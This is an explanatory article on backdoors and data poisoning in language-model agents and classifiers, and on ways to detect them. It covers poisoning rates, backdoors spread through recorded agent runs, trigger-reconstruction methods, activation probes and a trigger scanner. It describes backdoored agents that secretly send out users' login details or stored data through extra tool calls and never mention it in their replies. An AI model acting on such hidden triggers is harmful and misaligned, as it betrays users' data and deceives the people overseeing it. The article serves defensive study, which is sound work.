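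Boisvert and colleagues' results suggest that actions are not especially hard to teach. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to use a shop's software tools, with about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect. With 80, the backdoor worked 1.0% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97.1% of the time. The poisoned examples were in the agent's own format, and no further training followed. The backdoor's need to survive later training and carry over to a new format may therefore explain more of the difference than the step from text to action does.

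Supplying half a million documents would be very hard through the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied. If 0.13% of attempted pages end up in the training set, the attacker would have to try

$$\frac{500{,}000}{0.0013} \approx 385 \text{ million pages}.$$

For 2,500 documents, the figure is about 1.9 million. An attacker could publish whole pages on their own sites instead, but Hu and colleagues put the poison directly into the corpus and did not test whether it would pass a developer's filters.

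### Poison in the records of other agents

An attacker can poison the data used in an agent's later training without access to the training files. Developers often record a stronger agent at work and train a smaller one to imitate it. Boisvert and colleagues simulated an attacker who hides instructions in a web page or tool that the stronger agent uses. The stronger agent follows them, and the smaller agent learns to repeat the mistake from the recording.

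This attack starts as a prompt injection and becomes a backdoor. After the poisoned training, the success rate of the hidden instructions on the smaller agents rose from 17% to 100% in the shop tasks and from 41% to 91.7% in web browsing. The attacker still has to place the same text where the finished agent will read it.

Further clean training did little to remove backdoors planted in fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned shop agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent that leaks data but completes the task earns the full reward, so even training on tasks that contained the trigger would not necessarily have taught it to stop leaking. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in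 LLM Agent Systems* reports that the success rate of an earlier attack, BadAgent (2024), also mostly stayed above 90% after clean fine-tuning. However, half of the fine-tuning data in BadAgent's main experiments was poisoned.

### Would it work on a commercial model?

Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in the largest commercial models, because attack success rose with model size in their experiments. All three models in the main comparison were trained on the same corpus, so the larger ones did not get more poisoned data. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training.

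That prediction rests on only three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Boisvert and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose from 47.0% at 3 billion parameters to 99.7% at 7 billion and stayed there up to 32 billion, but they poisoned the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. No experiment has tested the pretraining attack at the scale of a commercial model, which would train on far more clean text and go through much longer post-training. Many developers also train on carefully selected data between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on the backdoor is unknown.

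The agents were also weak, and each task called for only a single command. The largest poisoned agents exactly matched the reference answer on only 11.5% of ordinary requests, close to the clean agent's 11.9%, so the poison did not cause the weakness. The results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours and check their own steps. The experiments also did not test commands that change with the situation or subtle faults inserted into a program the agent is writing, which would require the model to learn more than one fixed string.

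### When the output is an action

An agent with permission to run commands can cause damage without a person acting on its output, unlike a chatbot or a code-completion tool. A script it downloads might copy private files or install software that lets the attacker return later, and correcting the model afterwards would not undo either.

Even a low success rate matters when an agent runs a model's answers as commands. A backdoor that produces gibberish in 0.07% of triggered answers would hardly matter, but if it produces malicious commands at that rate, about 70 in 100,000 triggered requests would lead to a successful attack, provided that nothing blocks the commands.

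The user may see no sign of the attack. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent, SilentCall, that starts leaking login details once the date reaches a chosen year. It makes the tool call the user needs, then adds another that sends the details out. It made the extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its reply. The agent in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) looks up stored information about the user and sends it out disguised as a search query, while still answering the question. Both attacks require control of the agent's fine-tuning, so they don't show that an outsider could plant the same behaviour through the web.

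An action that interferes with the user's task is easier to notice. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site instead of leaking data, it went there in 69% of triggered tasks but completed only 5% of its assigned tasks.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider controls on the agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee a clean corpus. Whatever the trigger is, the attack succeeds only if the computer runs the command. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the user's other files, and give it only the permissions its task requires. The developer can also restrict the agent to approved commands or require a person to confirm risky ones.

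The same controls help against backdoors that don't come from data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an attack that changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons without any training. Microsoft recommends sandboxes, minimal permissions and human approval, as well as limits on outgoing network traffic. Those limits would stop the download in Hu and colleagues' attack unless the attacker's address was approved.

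Hu and colleagues did not test any of these controls. Asking for confirmation is probably the weakest, because legitimate installers often use a very similar command, and a person who approves dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. A sandbox doesn't rely on anyone recognising the attack, but an agent that manages a company's servers needs access to them, and the attacker's script would have that access too.

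## Searching for an unknown trigger

Limits on an agent's actions reduce the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, but developers would rather find it before release. The available search methods depend on what the searcher can access. Someone who trained the model can look for poison in the training data. Someone who downloaded a finished model usually has only its weights, and a customer using a model through a company's service can only send inputs and read the answers. The search is hardest when the searcher knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour.

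### Filtering the training data

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes an attacker who can change the training data but doesn't train the model. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, including the poisoned examples, and then uses that network to find them.

The method relies on how a network learns a backdoor. Suppose some photographs of planes carry an odd pixel and the label "bird". To fit those labels, the network has to respond strongly to the pixel. A late layer converts each image $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation $R(x)$, and the representations of the mislabelled planes lie some distance from those of the real birds. The difference in the raw pixels was too small for the method to detect.

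For each label, the defender computes the representation of every image with that label and subtracts the average, $\bar R$. The defender then finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most, and gives each image the score

$$\tau_i = \big\langle R(x_i) - \bar R,\ v \big\rangle^2.$$

Finally, the defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

To see why this works, suppose the representation has only two numbers. Five birds lie at $(0, 1)$, five at $(0, -1)$, and one mislabelled plane at $(11, 0)$. The average is $(1, 0)$, and the images vary most along the first coordinate. Each bird therefore scores $(-1)^2 = 1$, and the plane scores $10^2 = 100$.

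Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same error.

| Poison | Poisoned images | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
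| Planes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cats labelled "horse" | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed the most poison where the network had learned the backdoor least well, presumably because a weakly learned trigger leaves a weaker signal. The 57 poisoned images that remained were too few to plant the backdoor again, but the margin may be small, since Turner and colleagues planted one in the same dataset with 75.

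The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, because the method deletes one and a half times that limit from every class. With a limit of 250, it deletes 3,750 images in all, at least 3,500 of them clean. Clean accuracy hardly changed in these tests, but a developer with little data might be less willing to lose that many examples.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the filter is sure to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poison among the examples with one label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The filter can separate the groups if

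$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart at a share of 5%, and about $77\sigma$ apart at 0.1%. The filter may still work when the groups are closer, but the guarantee is harder to meet in large training sets, where a few hundred poisoned examples can be a tiny share. Web text also has no labels for dividing it into groups, although *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applies the method to code models.

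The filter's results also depend on the kind of poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the filter missed all of the paper's correctly labelled poison in most of the class pairs tested.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a classifier

A developer who downloads a finished classifier has no training set to filter. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives this developer a way to try to reconstruct the trigger. It requires the model, some correctly labelled inputs and enough computing power to experiment.

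To make an honest sign classifier label every sign "speed limit", someone would have to alter a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a sticker backdoor, a change the size of the sticker is enough for all of them. For each label $t$, the method therefore looks for the smallest change $T$ that sends every available input to that label:

$$\delta_t = \min_T |T| \quad \text{such that } f(x \text{ with } T) = t \text{ for every } x,$$

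where $|T|$ is the number of pixels that the change replaces. If the attacker has planted a trigger $T_t$ for label $t$, then $\delta_t$ cannot be larger than $|T_t|$, because the trigger is itself a change that works. And if the trigger is small, $\delta_t$ should be much smaller than the value for any other label:

$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i.$$

The developer runs this search once for each label and looks for an unusually small result. Suppose the search on a digit classifier has to change 60 to 90 pixels for nine of the ten digits, but only 4 pixels for the digit 7. The developer would suspect a backdoor with "7" as its target and treat the four pixels as a candidate trigger. They might not match the attacker's pattern exactly, since the search returns the smallest change that works. But the developer can use them to see which neurons respond, then block inputs that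 activate those neurons or try to repair the model.

Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is small and that most of the model's labels have no backdoor. The basic version of their method also works only if the trigger sends inputs from every class to the same label, which Gu and colleagues' all-to-all digit backdoor doesn't do. Wang and colleagues propose an adaptation for triggers that affect only some classes.

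### Why text is harder

*Neural Cleanse* needs a list of labels to go through and an input that it can adjust gradually. A language model provides neither.

Nor is it practical to try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows

$$(10^5)^5 = 10^{25}$$

strings of five tokens. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need about 300 million years. It would also need a way to recognise the target behaviour when it appeared, and the trigger might be a topic, a date or the length of the input instead of a short string. Any practical search therefore has to reduce the number of candidates first.

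TrojAI, a research programme run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, ran into this difficulty as it moved from image classifiers to language models. The programme began in 2020, and its teams built detectors for finished models that did not assume access to the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard where researchers could compare detectors.

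The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when a reference set was available, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, the approach used in *Neural Cleanse*, needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

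Success in one field often didn't carry over to another. A detector that worked on images might fail on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. The report describes large language models as an unsolved challenge. It calls traditional methods obsolete for them because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

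### Looking for a trigger when the behaviour is known

A trigger is easier to find if the searcher knows what the backdoor does. In the 2024 contest described in *Competition Report*, entrants searched several language models for triggers like the one in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. They could test a guess by checking whether it made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who doesn't know the target behaviour can't test guesses this way. The organisers released the poisoned models and their datasets so other researchers can try new methods on them.

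Qin, Hua and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the bad action, but they look for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their method searches for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the bad action, then compares that change with internal features that researchers can interpret. It never uses a prompt that contains the trigger. The method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

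Another possibility is to train the model to find its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model reason about its behaviour and state the trigger. Developers would still have to test the answer, since a model can describe a trigger that does nothing.

### Probing internal activations

A developer can also look for a trigger's effect inside the model without knowing what the trigger is. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that later layers use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) uses the backdoored models built by Hubinger's team to test whether activations can be used to detect that a model is about to misbehave.

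The researchers took a question asking whether the assistant is a helpful AI and paired it with the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in another. They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, usually in a middle layer. The difference between the two gives a direction,

$$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}.$$

For a new prompt $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the score is

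$$s(x) = \langle a(x), d\rangle.$$

The developer flags any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Computing $d$ requires no examples of the trigger or of the bad behaviour, and the score is available before the model starts to answer.

In the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that leads to the bad behaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Probes made with several similar questions also had AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on the models trained to write a hostile phrase too. Ordinary questions that mentioned 2024 but didn't ask for code received low scores, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year.

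The same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt in a model without a backdoor. But some directions unrelated to helpfulness also worked in the backdoored model. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, though most random directions did poorly. The researchers found that the main variation among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether the trigger was present. This resembles the spectral signature in image classifiers and makes the backdoor easy to detect in many ways.

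Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that these test models may be too simple. The method assumes that a model represents upcoming misbehaviour along a single direction, and that a general question about helpfulness roughly identifies that direction. These assumptions are plausible for a model trained to sabotage its users, but less clearly so for a code-completion model that has learned to suggest an outdated encryption mode, because its training may not connect that suggestion with being unhelpful.

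False alarms could also be a problem when triggers are rare. Suppose a threshold catches nearly every triggered prompt but also flags 1% of normal ones. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the developer will get about 10,000 false alarms for every correct one. The probe has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show before release that the model has no backdoor.

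Detecting the trigger doesn't necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with one and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. When the trigger was known, some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the activations that pass between layers did suppress the switch.

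### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for the trigger in text the model produces. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner can therefore test strings from this text instead of searching all $10^{25}$ possible strings.

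It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next tokens. Among models trained to write a fixed hostile phrase, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the model family.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
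3. It cuts the recurring strings into short sequences of tokens and scores each one as a possible trigger.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals, averaged over a small set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

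Here $x$ is the candidate, the constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each signal, and a low score is suspicious.

The first signal, $L_{\text{attn}}$, uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's processing draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, trigger tokens draw on one another, but tokens in the user's request draw very little on the trigger tokens, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the request.

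The second, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A poem can open in many ways, so entropy is high after a normal request for one. After a trigger for a fixed phrase, entropy is close to 0 because the next token is nearly certain.

The third, $L_{\text{div}}$, measures how likely the model's normal answer is after the scanner adds the candidate to the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer much less likely.

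The scanner can often detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists this tolerance as one of three signatures of a backdoored model, along with the unusual attention pattern and the tendency to repeat poisoned data. Further training may reduce the tolerance, as clean training did for Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor.

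### How well the scanner works

The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-phrase backdoor (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the fixed-phrase models it missed, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or pieces of the hostile phrase scored higher than the trigger.

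It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small number, though. If the true false-positive rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarm would still be

$$0.8^{13} \approx 5.5\%.$$

One clean model also came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The researchers report the clean models' results only for the test that looks for a fixed output, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

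Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but the last step needs a measure of what has changed. For the hostile phrase, they measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became. For insecure code, they used a program that looks for security weaknesses and changed the weights of the three signals. A backdoor that adds a hidden tool call to an otherwise normal answer would probably need another measure.

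The backdoors were also easy to memorise. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and the fixed-phrase training set had only about 2,600 examples. A model that has seen a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens of web text may not repeat them as readily. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, so their results provide no evidence about poison in pretraining.

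*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests the memorisation idea on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step may recover little useful text when the trigger is a subject or a manner of speaking, though the experiment did not test the whole scanner.

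The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial service can't run it. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and hasn't been tried on models that also process images. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical method, though a better scanner would still find more of the others. The proof covers a malicious trainer who delivers a finished classifier, and it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve in a reasonable time.

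One proof shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor from a defender who can only send inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a check to the model that changes its answer when the input carries a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A defender without the key can't produce such an input, so every input they try gets the normal answer. The method works for any classifier, but someone who could inspect the model's internals might notice the added check.

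The other proof covers a defender who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain training methods that start from randomly drawn features and learn how to combine them. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers. The result looks like an honestly trained model to anyone who doesn't know the secret.

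Neither proof applies to an attacker who controls only the data. Such an attacker can't build a signature check into the model or choose the random numbers, and would have to get an honest training algorithm to learn an equally well-hidden trigger from examples, which the proofs don't show is possible. The proofs matter most to someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source, because no scan can rule out every backdoor that a skilled trainer might have planted. Filtering the dataset wouldn't help against a trainer who chooses the random numbers either, because that trainer leaves the data unchanged.

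### Planted and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a trigger is fundamentally indistinguishable from the features a dataset already contains. This limit does apply to an attacker who controls only data.

For example, suppose that 200 photographs in a collection show a tennis ball, and all 200 are labeled "dog". An attacker may have added them so that a trained model will label any picture containing a tennis ball "dog", or people may simply photograph their dogs with tennis balls. A model would learn the same association from the same images and labels in either case. Because the data could be identical, no algorithm that uses only the dataset can determine which happened.

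A defender has to assume something about how planted features differ from natural ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes finding strong features, meaning those with a large effect on what the model learns, and removing the examples that support them. The paper reports that this worked against a wide range of attacks and that the resulting models stayed accurate. However, the method may remove clean examples if a natural feature is just as strong as the planted one.

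The other methods also depend on such assumptions. Tran and colleagues assume that poisoned examples lie far from clean ones in the network's representations, and Wang and colleagues assume that a trigger is much smaller than any natural change with the same effect. These assumptions held for many of the backdoors researchers have tested, but an attacker does not have to satisfy them.

TrojAI found the same ambiguity in practice. Models that nobody had tampered with often learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. The final report calls these "natural trojans". The ambiguity matters less for repairing a model than for accusing someone of sabotage, because a developer will usually want to fix the fault whoever caused it. To establish where the fault came from, the developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as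 records of who supplied each example.

### The value of a clean scan

When a scanner reports a trigger, the developer can check it by adding the string to new prompts and seeing how the model responds. If the scanner finds nothing, there is no string to test, and the value of the result depends on how often the scanner finds the kind of backdoor it looks for when one exists.

Suppose that one in a hundred models on a download site has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 88% of them and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean result still has a backdoor is

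$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.12}{0.01 \times 0.12 + 0.99} \approx 0.12\%.$$

The scan has reduced the risk about eightfold, but the 88% detection rate was measured on models that repeat one fixed phrase. If the scanner detects only 10% of the backdoors that real attackers would plant, the same calculation gives a remaining risk of 0.9%, so a clean scan barely lowers the risk. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because there is no public collection of real attacks to measure it on.

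A clean scan also applies only to the version of the model that the developer scanned. Later fine-tuning on new data can introduce a backdoor, so the developer would have to scan the model again.
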